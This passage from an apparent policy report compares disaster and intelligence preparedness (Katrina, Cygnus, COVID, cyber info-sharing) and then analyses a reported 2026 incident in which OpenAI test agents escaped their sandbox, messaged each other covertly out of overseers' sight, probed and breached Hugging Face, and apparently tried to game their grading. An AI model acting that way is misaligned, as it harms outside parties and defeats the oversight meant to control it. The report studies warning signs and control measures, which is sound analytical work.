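Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants the law to address his concerns about free speech, has been the main obstacle to a long-term renewal, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups warn that another lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair software vulnerabilities. They say the administration has made clear that the clearinghouse depends on the act's protections.

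Supporters credit the act with helping the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises businesses on these matters, says that cooperation between companies and the government contained the intruders within the United States and led to warnings for 80 other countries. But this cooperation came after the group had broken in, and companies might have cooperated in such a serious case without the act.

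The act's protections lapsed for about six weeks in 2025. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the effect on sharing appears to have been limited. This weakens the claim that day-to-day sharing depends on the act, but the lapse was short, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protections. A permanent repeal might gradually discourage them from sharing.

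### What the record can prove

The United States has not suffered another attack on the scale of September 2001, but this is weak evidence that information sharing worked. The government also strengthened cockpit doors, hired more counterterrorism staff and attacked al Qaeda in Afghanistan. All these changes came within a few years and affected the whole country, and there is no similar country without the reforms to use as a comparison.

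Attacks of this size are also too rare for their number to show reliably whether the reforms worked. If, for illustration, they would happen at random about once a decade without any reforms, there would be about a 41% chance of one or none in 20 years. If the reforms halved the rate, that chance would rise to about 74%. Twenty years with one attack or none would therefore be consistent with either rate.

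The public record of individual plots is incomplete. Agencies keep some successes secret to protect their sources, so the lack of published examples does not prove that fusion centres or the NCTC achieved little. But agencies also choose which successes to announce, often when they want money or legal powers, and outsiders cannot see how many similar leads produced nothing.

The evidence suggests that sharing can stop an attack when one organisation has a specific lead and another can act on it, as in the cargo plot. It is less reliable for discovering an unfamiliar threat from scattered reports, because someone must first recognise that the reports are related. For the same reason, giving an organisation access to everything does little good if its staff do not think they are responsible for looking.

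Congress could learn more without publishing secrets. For each foiled plot, its intelligence committees could ask which piece of information was decisive, whether one agency had received it from another, and whether the rules before 2004 would have blocked that exchange. They could then publish only the totals. They could also have agencies plant harmless test leads in different databases and record how often analysts connected them.

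## Whether plans and exercises improve the response

Jack Davis's case for strategic warning depended partly on the idea that a prepared government can limit the damage from a disaster it did not foresee. Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19 are good tests of this idea, because American and British officials had rehearsed for similar disasters less than four years earlier. The exercises exposed serious weaknesses, many of which remained when the real disasters came.

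### What a usable plan contains

A contingency plan needs a trigger for the response, someone to make the decisions, legal authority for the measures, the equipment and money to carry them out, and people who have practised doing so.

The trigger for a plan can affect how agencies respond. On 30 August 2005, the day after Katrina's final landfall, the US secretary of homeland security declared it an "incident of national significance" rather than a catastrophic event. The US Comptroller General, quoted by Jensen, said that federal agencies therefore generally waited for the affected states to request help. He thought that declaring a catastrophic event would have produced a faster and more aggressive response.

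Two official inquiries found other gaps. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of a US Senate committee's 2006 report, examined the preparations for Katrina. Baroness Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, examined the country's pandemic preparations.

| Part of the plan | What it should settle | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When to start each measure | Britain had no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown |
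| Decision-maker | Who gives orders and who carries them out | After Katrina, the federal disaster agency and the Red Cross disagreed about their roles |
| Legal authority | What the law allows, and whom it empowers | London controlled the British border, but Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own health powers |
| Resources | Where staff, equipment and money will come from | New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers |
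| Rehearsal | Whether the people involved can do the job | No British exercise had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown |

One gap can make the rest of a plan useless. Buses reserved for an evacuation can't move anyone without drivers. In the 1998 hijacked-jet exercise, fighter planes could not help because there was no way to get permission to fire.

### Planning for scenarios and for capabilities

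In scenario-based planning, planners imagine a particular event, such as an influenza pandemic, and decide who would do what. In capability-based planning, they develop abilities that would be useful in many events, for example by building laboratories that can quickly expand testing for any disease.

Planning for a scenario makes people work out details, but the resulting plan may not suit a different event. Britain's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, concentrated on influenza, although officials thought they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases. Sir Christopher Wormald, the most senior official at the health department, told the inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans, period". Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, favoured general capabilities because nobody can prepare a specific response to every eventuality.

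But planners still have to imagine an event to decide how large a capability should be. Before COVID-19, Britain could trace the contacts of people with dangerous infections such as Ebola, but Public Health England, the agency responsible, expected to deal with a few hundred cases at most. When the pandemic arrived, the country had to build mass testing and tracing from scratch.

South Korea's preparations for MERS helped it respond to COVID-19, which is caused by a different coronavirus. After a MERS outbreak in 2015, the country added hospital isolation beds and created a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing. In January 2020, it was able to detect COVID-19 cases and quickly isolate people who might be contagious.

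Britain's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, known as Operation Yellowhammer, had mixed effects. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that they had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy and had increased its stockpiles of critical medicines. But officials had paused much of their pandemic planning to do this work. Dowden had reason to defend the decision, and it is hard to tell whether the staff and supplies made up for the lost planning.

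### Plans that mainly reassure

An unworkable plan can do harm by making people feel safe. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (1999) studied plans for rebuilding society after a nuclear war, evacuating huge numbers of people after a reactor meltdown and cleaning up enormous oil spills. He called these plans "fantasy documents". In his view, they had no chance of succeeding but gave organisations and the public "symbols of control, order, and stability".

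In a paper on the Shoreham nuclear power station in New York, Clarke and Perrow argued that organisations also use plans to justify increasingly complex systems. Such plans are often wildly unrealistic because their writers have little or no experience of the disaster they are planning for. If this is right, an emergency plan can increase the danger by helping a risky project win approval.

Lee Clarke chose to study disasters that nobody could rehearse at full scale, so his cases do not show that most plans are fantasies. But planners can check a hurricane plan by counting buses, drivers and hospital beds. His argument is most useful as a reason to ask whether anyone would find out before a disaster that a plan could not work.

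### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In 1998, Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. The near miss persuaded Louisiana's emergency planners that they were not ready for a direct hit, and in August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to fund a plan. FEMA paid for some preliminary research the following year but did not fund the main work until March 2004.

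Sean Fontenot, who had been in charge of planning at the state's emergency office, testified that planners had 53 days to organise an exercise that would normally take six months to a year (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, hearing, 2006). Planners usually write a plan and then test it, but this time they used the exercise to write one.

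More than 300 people took part in an exercise in July 2004. In the scenario, a slow-moving Category 3 storm called Hurricane Pam flooded New Orleans and killed 67,000 people. Participants worked on subjects including rescue, shelter and medical care. The contractor, IEM, turned their notes into a 120-page draft plan.

State officials had dropped pre-landfall evacuation from the exercise to reduce the cost. FEMA's Wayne Fairley later said the state thought it "had that segment in hand" because it already had an evacuation plan, routes and maps. But a FEMA study published in 2002 had found that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport. This omission fits Lee Clarke's argument well, since having a plan gave officials a reason not to test it.

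The follow-up was slow. FEMA postponed a session planned for September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for participants' travel. A workshop on transport took place in late July 2005. Its participants estimated that less than 10% of the planning for moving people was complete. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before a storm, but no level of government arranged the buses.

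Katrina struck a month later, on 29 August. More than 1,500 people died, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). FEMA had recognised the resemblance to Pam two days before landfall, when a briefing warned that the storm's effects would be worse than the exercise had projected.

The exercise still improved the response. Rescue crews used a system from the workshops in which they would take people to dry ground and other teams would then move them to medical staging areas. The crews saved thousands of people, some of whom were taken on to staging areas at two of the three sites planners had envisaged. Many others waited for days on dry ground without food or water, because nobody had arranged transport to take them further.

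This contrast is useful evidence because both cases involved the same storm and the same agencies. The response worked better where planners had agreed on the details than where they had left them unfinished. But rescue may also have been easier to organise than transport, which required thousands of vehicles and drivers from different organisations. IEM's chief executive told the Senate that Pam had saved lives, which is plausible, though IEM had run the exercise.

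### The American pandemic playbook and Crimson Contagion

In 2016, the Obama administration produced a playbook for responding to dangerous outbreaks of infectious disease. The Covid Crisis Group, a panel led by Philip Zelikow of the 9/11 Commission, wrote in a 2023 book that the playbook "did not actually diagram any plays" and left out how to contain a pandemic heading for the United States. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the COVID War* (2023) quotes the passage.

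The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020) quotes a New York Times account of the scenario, in which a respiratory virus began in China, air travellers spread it, and officials detected the first US cases in Chicago. The exercise projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

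The 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise revealed funding shortfalls, confusion about who was in charge and inconsistent responses from cities and states. According to the Times, as reported by HuffPost, the Trump administration did little to act on many of these lessons. HHS's final report, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report*, is dated January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading.

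Even a determined government could not have changed the law, found the money and built up supplies in the five months after Crimson Contagion. It could have done more to settle who was in charge, which would have taken less time and money. The exercise is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than the British case, in which officials had more than three years to act.

In an NPR interview published by GBH as *What lessons have we learned from the covid pandemic* (2023), Zelikow said that the United States had the best science and was willing to spend the most money. He thought the problem was in "knowing what to do and being ready to do it". The instructions missing from the playbook support his view, though leaders might not have followed better ones.

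### Exercise Cygnus and the wrong pandemic

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic in Britain. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, with up to half the population affected and between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise showed that the country's plans, policies and capabilities were insufficient for a severe pandemic. It produced 22 lessons, including the need for more capacity in hospitals and social care.

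Ministers discussed the results in February 2017 and set up a board to act on them. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018. But the ministerial committee that had created it never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

Officials blamed Operation Yellowhammer for much of the delay. Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway, because a lack of resources had already slowed its work. The Cabinet Office had moved resources between competing demands during at least 32 emergencies since 2009, so the interruption was not unusual.

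Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the board had reassured him, because there was a "resourced structure" to deal with the problems. This explanation also helps excuse his own inaction. But if he remembered correctly, the board gave him the kind of reassurance that Lee Clarke attributed to fantasy documents, even though the exercise had produced an honest finding that the country was unprepared.

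Hallett's best-known finding is that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The 2011 strategy assumed that officials would respond to the effects of a pandemic instead of trying to stop it from spreading. Cygnus began too late in its imaginary outbreak to test this assumption. When COVID-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned the strategy and improvised.

This criticism is easier to make in hindsight, because influenza was a reasonable danger to plan for and nobody could have known that a coronavirus would come first. But Britain already had a separate programme for dangerous infections such as MERS, which included small-scale contact tracing and isolation. Officials had held exercises on both influenza and these infections, so they could have asked before 2020 what would happen if one of the latter caused a pandemic, but they did not.

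Britain was also less prepared for influenza than the phrase "wrong pandemic" suggests. More capacity in hospitals and social care would have helped in either kind of pandemic. Cygnus had shown that it was needed, but the work was unfinished three years later.

### Comparing countries' preparedness

In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad considered the country one of the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. Britain's experience of COVID-19 is a reason to distrust such assessments, but comparing a country's preparedness with its death rate from the disease is harder than it seems.

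Death rates depend on much besides planning. Britain entered the pandemic with high levels of heart disease, diabetes and obesity, and its health services were already close to capacity. PBS's *Comprehensive review of how U.S. handled pandemic lays out lessons learned* reports the Covid Crisis Group's estimate that half a million fewer Americans would have died in the first two years if the country had matched European death rates. The estimate shows how badly the United States did compared with Europe, but because planning was not the only influence on death rates, it doesn't measure how many lives a better plan would have saved.

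Official death counts can also mislead. Governments had reported more than seven million COVID-19 deaths by March 2024, but the real number was probably far higher. A country with good laboratories will identify more of its COVID-19 deaths, so preparedness could make its record look worse. Comparing excess deaths, those above the number normally expected, reduces this problem but does not account for differences in age and health between countries.

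Assessments may also measure what a country has but not whether its leaders will use it. Britain could get credit for a written strategy that its government would abandon the first time it was tested.

South Korea and Taiwan provide better evidence that preparation works, because the inquiry could identify what each had built and how it helped. Taiwan, which had experienced the SARS epidemic of 2003, quickly expanded testing, quarantined people who might have been exposed and restricted international travel. Jeremy Hunt, who was responsible for much of the planning as Britain's health secretary from 2012 to 2018, suggested that learning from abroad might have allowed the country to avoid its first lockdown, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*.

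But neither case isolates the effect of a plan. Recent epidemics in both places may have made leaders quicker to act and citizens more willing to cooperate. Officials in East Asia also believed they could stop the virus spreading, whereas the British strategy assumed that a pandemic was bound to spread. Laboratories would have helped Britain less if its leaders had still believed this.

### Turning exercises into preparation

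The plans that worked had money, people with authority to carry them out, and someone who followed up on the findings. Small sums can matter if they pay for the next step. FEMA committed more than $1.5 million to the Hurricane Pam exercise, but a $15,000 shortfall still delayed the project. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered covering the shortfall.

Fixing the problems an exercise reveals takes authority, as responding to an emergency does. The organisers of Cygnus could identify a shortage of social care, but they could neither order local authorities to expand it nor give them the money to do so. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and other local bodies, took part. The Local Government Association did not see the conclusions until 2020, after another organisation had gone to court.

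Recent practice helps people remember what to do, but they may draw on an event unlike the one they face. During Cygnus, participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the current plans. South Korea's experience of MERS was a better guide to COVID-19 because both diseases required officials to find and isolate cases quickly. Exercises need to vary the threat so that participants don't just get better at handling the previous one.

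Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a red team of outside experts to challenge its design. Unless national security prevented it, governments would publish a report within three months of any emergency exercise and, within six, an action plan naming the organisation responsible for each step. These deadlines would make neglect easier to notice but would not fund improvements.

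Publishing reports can also become an end in itself. Birkland (2009) argued in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that officials often produce lessons-learned reports to prove that they have done something about a disaster. Hallett found a similar pattern in Britain, where exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly revealed the same problems with testing, tracing, isolation and border controls. A government could guard against this by starting each exercise with the faults found in the last one and asking the responsible organisations to show that they have fixed them.

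## Whether threats from advanced AI can be foreseen

In December 2024, Philip Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues asked in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* what might happen if powerful enemies used AI to inflict a "world-changing surprise" on the United States and its allies. Zelikow had directed the 9/11 Commission's staff, and his co-authors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, the president of RAND.

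In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, found that AI agents had broken into its computers. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. These belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was testing their hacking skills and did not know that they had broken in.

### The case for preparing

Zelikow and colleagues wanted the US government to take formal responsibility for judging two kinds of threat. The first is what hostile states and malicious people could do with the most advanced AI, including models quite unlike any that Western companies are building. The second is that people might lose control of a highly capable model that does not do what its makers intended.

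The paper opposed letting companies "grade their own homework". It did not ask the new government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States to repeat every company's tests, because a handful of companies had most of the money, staff and expertise. But the institutes needed enough skill to judge whether the tests were any good. Companies had little reason to study what an enemy might build, since the work was unlikely to be profitable and required secret intelligence they did not have.

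The boldest proposal was for governments to work with companies to build dangerous models and learn what an enemy could do. This closely follows the four-step warning method, with building the model replacing imagining the attack. The model shows which signs to look for, and intelligence agencies can then collect information on them while researchers design countermeasures.

Such research could cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Zelikow and colleagues saw this risk and wanted governments to regulate the work as they regulate research on the most dangerous pathogens. This now looks like their most perceptive point, because the breach of July 2026 began with a test of dangerous abilities, although a company rather than a government ran the test.

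The paper also called for allies to work together, because the companies' staff and suppliers are spread across many countries. A small group, built around the British and American institutes, would do the most sensitive research. The other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would not join automatically. A larger group would include the countries that supply chips and other equipment, and China could join it if it set up a safety institute. The widest group would share scientific findings with everyone.

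None of this depended on a particular forecast. Zelikow said in an interview with the Hoover Institution, which published the paper, that predictions about technologies this important usually turn out wrong. Some scientists feared that AI agents would escape control and others did not, and his group's answer was "we don't know who's right".

#### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre was working on Wall Street on the day of the September 11 attacks and left finance for national security. He is now a vice-president of RAND. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee what could follow if companies built AI that matched or surpassed people across a wide range of mental tasks:

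1. One country might suddenly gain a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber attack that leaves its enemy unable to retaliate.
2. Power might shift towards the countries that are best at adopting AI, which may not be the ones that invent it.
3. AI might teach people without expertise how to make dangerous weapons.
4. An AI system might act independently, against its makers' intentions, and resist being switched off.
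5. The race to build such systems might lead to war, even if the rivals are mistaken about what AI can do.

A measure against one problem can make another worse. In an interview with RAND, Mitre said a moratorium might stop an AI from escaping control but let China race ahead. A crash programme to win the race might provoke China to speed up too. He thought the government should at least know what the technology can do and let its cyber operators experiment with the latest models.

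Like the 2019 testimony that Dahl criticised, Mitre's list covers many dangers, but part of it is fairly specific. Under the fourth problem, Mitre described an AI with advanced programming skills that could "break out of the box" and act across cyberspace. He said this 16 months before the Hugging Face breach.

#### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, six heads of cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that they expected the most advanced AI to transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) urges organisations to limit outside access to their systems, install security fixes faster, deal with unsupported software, restrict who can use critical systems and rehearse their response to a breach.

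According to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, the agency heads cited no secret evidence, and their advice had largely been the same for decades. The Financial Times, quoted in The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, complained that the agency heads had not made clear what governments themselves were doing.

The second complaint is fairer than the first. The agencies had issued a strategic warning, and familiar precautions that help against many kinds of attack are a sensible response to such a warning. A more important limitation was that the agencies wrote about malicious people using AI and did not tell AI companies to watch their own agents, which broke into Hugging Face 19 days later.

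#### Harvard's pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism

In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a pre-mortem that starts from a major terrorist attack carried out with AI's help. They defined a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explains the findings in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The researchers considered two main routes to an attack. A terrorist might trick a company's model into helping or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Casper thinks a company that uses every available safeguard can make its model very secure, though not perfectly. He therefore expects an attack to involve either a poorly protected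 company model or an open-weight one, whose safeguards users can remove cheaply.

Casper sees credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by about six months, so he thinks one could match the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is more cautious in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It found that Sol and its closest rival had jumped well above the earlier trend in hacking ability, so past delays are a poor guide to how soon open models will catch up.

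The pre-mortem starts from the assumption that an attack has happened, so it cannot show how likely one is. It is more useful for showing where safeguards are weakest. Casper's belief that something will eventually happen comes from watching dangerous abilities spread from one model to the next.

Casper says that companies mainly consider biological, chemical and cyber attacks in their testing. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that they should treat conventional terrorism as equally important and hire people who understand it. This concern recalls Schelling's complaint that planners concentrate on a few vivid dangers. Comparisons with the September 11 attacks have also become common. On the eve of the attacks' 25th anniversary, Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) applied the 9/11 Commission's phrase "failure of imagination" to AI and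 drones.

### The case against planning around the worst

#### Weakened safety standards

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think speculation about catastrophe has already done harm. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they contrast today's AI companies with the engineers who developed risk analysis for nuclear power. One of these engineers, Chauncey Starr, held that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk and public institutions should decide whether to accept it. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life.

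No public body has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap themselves, using claims about a race with China and threats to human existence to justify rapid adoption. Engineering terms such as "red-teaming" have also acquired looser meanings. Khlaaf and West fear that, as a result, the armed forces will adopt unreliable AI that would fail ordinary safety tests and that enemies could exploit.

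Like Zelikow and colleagues, they wanted a judgement independent of the companies, and they are persuasive about who should decide. But they do not show that loss of control is too speculative to study. They described AI as a tool for automation or for supporting decisions rather than a weapon in itself, which is hard to reconcile with agents that attacked a company without being told to. A limit on deaths is also hard to apply to a new kind of failure, because nobody knows how often it will happen.

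#### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. It recommends identifying specific risks and building defences against each, rather than treating every uncontrolled agent as the start of a catastrophe.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* revised some of AI as Normal Technology's earlier views after the breach. It admits that they gave too little attention to accidents during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

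But they believe the breach also supports their view that danger will grow gradually. The public learned about misbehaving agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. Companies therefore have time to improve "control", meaning external restrictions on an agent. They think this would achieve more at present than further work on "alignment", meaning changes to the agent itself.

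Gradual change helps only if somebody notices the early signs and acts on them. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. The evidence that agents hide their tracks badly comes from agents that got caught, so it has the same selection bias as Dahl's collection of failed plots.

#### Doubts among security specialists

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, expects terrorists to rely mostly on ordinary commercial and open-source AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that many claims about the subject rest on "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use", and predicts "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effects. Broekaret and Clarke, who based their assessment on how Islamic State and similar groups had adopted earlier technologies, also wanted a sober view, but advised counterterrorism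 agencies not to overlook rare, extreme events or the spread of open-source models.

Cyber security has a history of false alarms. People have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s, as ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* points out in an interview with Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the hacking abilities of advanced AI. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple methods and find it harder to make money from a break-in than to break in.

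Past behaviour is good evidence of what criminals and terrorists will do when they copy methods that have worked before. It is less useful for predicting new methods, as the FAA discovered with suicide hijacking. It is also of little use for predicting accidents inside AI companies, because these don't depend on terrorists adopting a new method.

#### The fear of falling behind China

Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, took the Five Eyes warning as evidence of a threat from China, although the agency heads had not mentioned the country. He told CyberScoop that China was months or even weeks away from matching American AI, and that federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators urgently needed to use American models to find their own weaknesses.

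People who worry about China draw different conclusions from that worry. The article in Breaking Defense argues for preventing a terrorist attack partly because an attack would lead to heavy regulation, which could slow American companies to China's benefit. Khlaaf and West think that hurried adoption of AI could itself put the United States at a disadvantage.

If Garbarino is right about how close China is, an American lead would offer only brief protection. That strengthens the case for defences that work against anyone's AI, including an American company's own agents.

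### How AI differs from a surprise attack

The older warning methods were designed for a government watching a foreign enemy, but much of the most important information about AI belongs to private companies. Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that this was a critical difference from nuclear energy, where governments did the main work and had the main capabilities. A government that wants early warning of an AI accident depends on what a company notices and is willing to disclose.

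The danger may also come from an AI system rather than a human enemy. Threats of retaliation are unlikely to deter a program, and there may be no secret plan for a spy to steal. But a developer can run the system repeatedly, record everything it does and change it, which no intelligence agency could do with al Qaeda.

Developers can also teach a system bad habits by accident. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI found agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their assigned tools did not work. Some were rewarded for succeeding this way, which can reinforce the behaviour, so part of the company's training was in effect helping to create the threat that its security staff had to detect.

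AI also changes faster than an army does. The UK's AI Security Institute measures the longest hacking task that a model can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then did much better than that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The revised rate means nearly a sixfold increase in a year, rather than nearly a threefold one.

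The institute also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In results published in May, the best model succeeded in six of ten attempts. By July, Epoch AI reported that two newer models could do it consistently. A company that chose its precautions in the spring could find them out of date by the summer. The institute cautioned that such tests do not show how well AI would perform against a real company's defences.

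### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had reduced their usual refusals to help with hacking to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. A Reuters investigation, reported in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, found that an agent tried to get out around 9 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July.

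Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI realised the system was its own only after this announcement. The companies first discussed the breach on or around 20 July, and OpenAI made its role public the next day. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later examined some of OpenAI's records. They found that about 1,200 agents that were not meant to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They were apparently trying to find out how OpenAI would grade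 them so that they could do better on the test.

#### What people had predicted

Zelikow and Mitre had described the general danger of losing control of an AI system, and specialists had also seen smaller examples. Saxe told ChinaTalk that "we could have predicted this", and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, a testing company called Irregular and the British institute had all had similar incidents in the previous year or so.

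Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about ability. Several independent tests had shown that the latest models could find unknown flaws in real software and use them to break into realistic systems. Epoch AI published its analysis the day after OpenAI's announcement, so hindsight may have made the evidence look clearer. But the testers had recorded their results without knowing about the breach, and Epoch AI accepted that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

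Hugging Face said the attack fitted the "agentic attacker" scenario that the security industry had been expecting, according to ITWeb's *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*. But people who expect an attack by an AI agent may picture a criminal directing it. Tests of hacking skill show what an agent can do when asked, but not whether it will attack an outside company unprompted, and the earlier incidents were better evidence of that.

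#### The signs before July

| Date in 2026 | Sign | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents used two hijacked accounts to send unusual files to Hugging Face, apparently looking for weaknesses | OpenAI did not detect the probing at the time |
| May | Agents began exchanging messages on an obscure German wiki | Outside researchers found about 18,000 messages after the breach |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a covert message board, and others reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using the board a month later |
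| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |

The first sign came to light only months later, when an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, examined the activity. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, in The Straits Times, reports his argument that catching the activity in May could have prevented the July breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. They found no evidence that the agents got into Hugging Face's systems during that probing.

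This activity is easy to pick out now that everyone knows which company the agents attacked. The alarm of 27 June is stronger evidence of a mistake, because the staff did not need hindsight to understand it. They had already established that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended. According to Sabin, OpenAI later acknowledged that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

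This looks more like a failure to act than a failure of imagination. There may also have been a failure to share information, if the on-call staff did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. That knowledge would have given them good reason to treat the alarm as part of a pattern. Saxe thinks OpenAI believed it had solved the problem after detecting earlier escapes. If so, this was a fixed assumption like those that misled Israel.

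#### Applying the four steps

The first step is to imagine the attack. OpenAI was asking agents with reduced restrictions to break into systems, so it needed to consider what they might do if they could not complete the task as intended. The British institute had accidentally given a model an impossible hacking challenge, and the model had tried to gain access to the system running the test. An attack by OpenAI's agents was easier to foresee than the use of airliners in 2001, because the agents' skills and the barrier around them were already known.

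The second step would have produced a short list of indicators, including unauthorised internet access, unexpected communication between agents and interference with monitoring. OpenAI's staff had seen the first two by the end of May. One source told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, but Reuters could not establish a link to the July breach. OpenAI seems mainly to have lacked an agreed response to each sign. If a rule had required staff to stop the test whenever agents communicated without permission, the on-call team would not have had to judge how serious the alarm was.

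Collecting information on these signs should have been easier for OpenAI than for a government watching a foreign army, since the agents were running on its own computers. Its monitoring caught the activity in June but missed the probing in May. OpenAI learned of the July attack from the victim, Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion largely with AI of its own. Even after Hugging Face's announcement, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July.

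The last step is defence, and experts disagree about how much was possible. Many security professionals blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that the breach was clear evidence that the world doesn't know how to build such systems safely. AI as Normal Technology sides with the security professionals on the July breach, arguing that known methods of control would have prevented it, but says those methods probably won't contain more capable agents without further research.

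## Reporting and sharing information about AI incidents

In July 2026, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken into its servers but did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know about the break-in. Like the CIA and the FBI in 2001, each company had facts that the other needed.

### Who knows what

Developers usually know the most about an incident, since they can look up which instructions an agent received and what it did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes critical information about the abilities of advanced AI as "siloed in private companies". When an agent interferes with an organisation, that organisation sees only the effects, such as strange traffic on its network. Government agencies know about the foreign states and criminals who want to steal or misuse AI, but they can't share everything they know without revealing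 their sources.

AI companies and the US government both have reasons to withhold information. CSET expects companies to resist revealing new abilities to competitors, and to hesitate to report harm because doing so could damage their reputations. The government may want foreign rivals to remain unsure of what American AI can do. But CSET warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad, and it wants enough public disclosure for outsiders to respond to new dangers.

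Sometimes nobody outside the developer can tell whose agent was involved, or even that an agent was involved. A police department that receives an online tip can't easily tell that an AI wrote it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends more reliable methods of tracing agents to their developers. With such a method, Hugging Face might have been able to call OpenAI as soon as it found the intruders.

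### Delays in detecting and reporting

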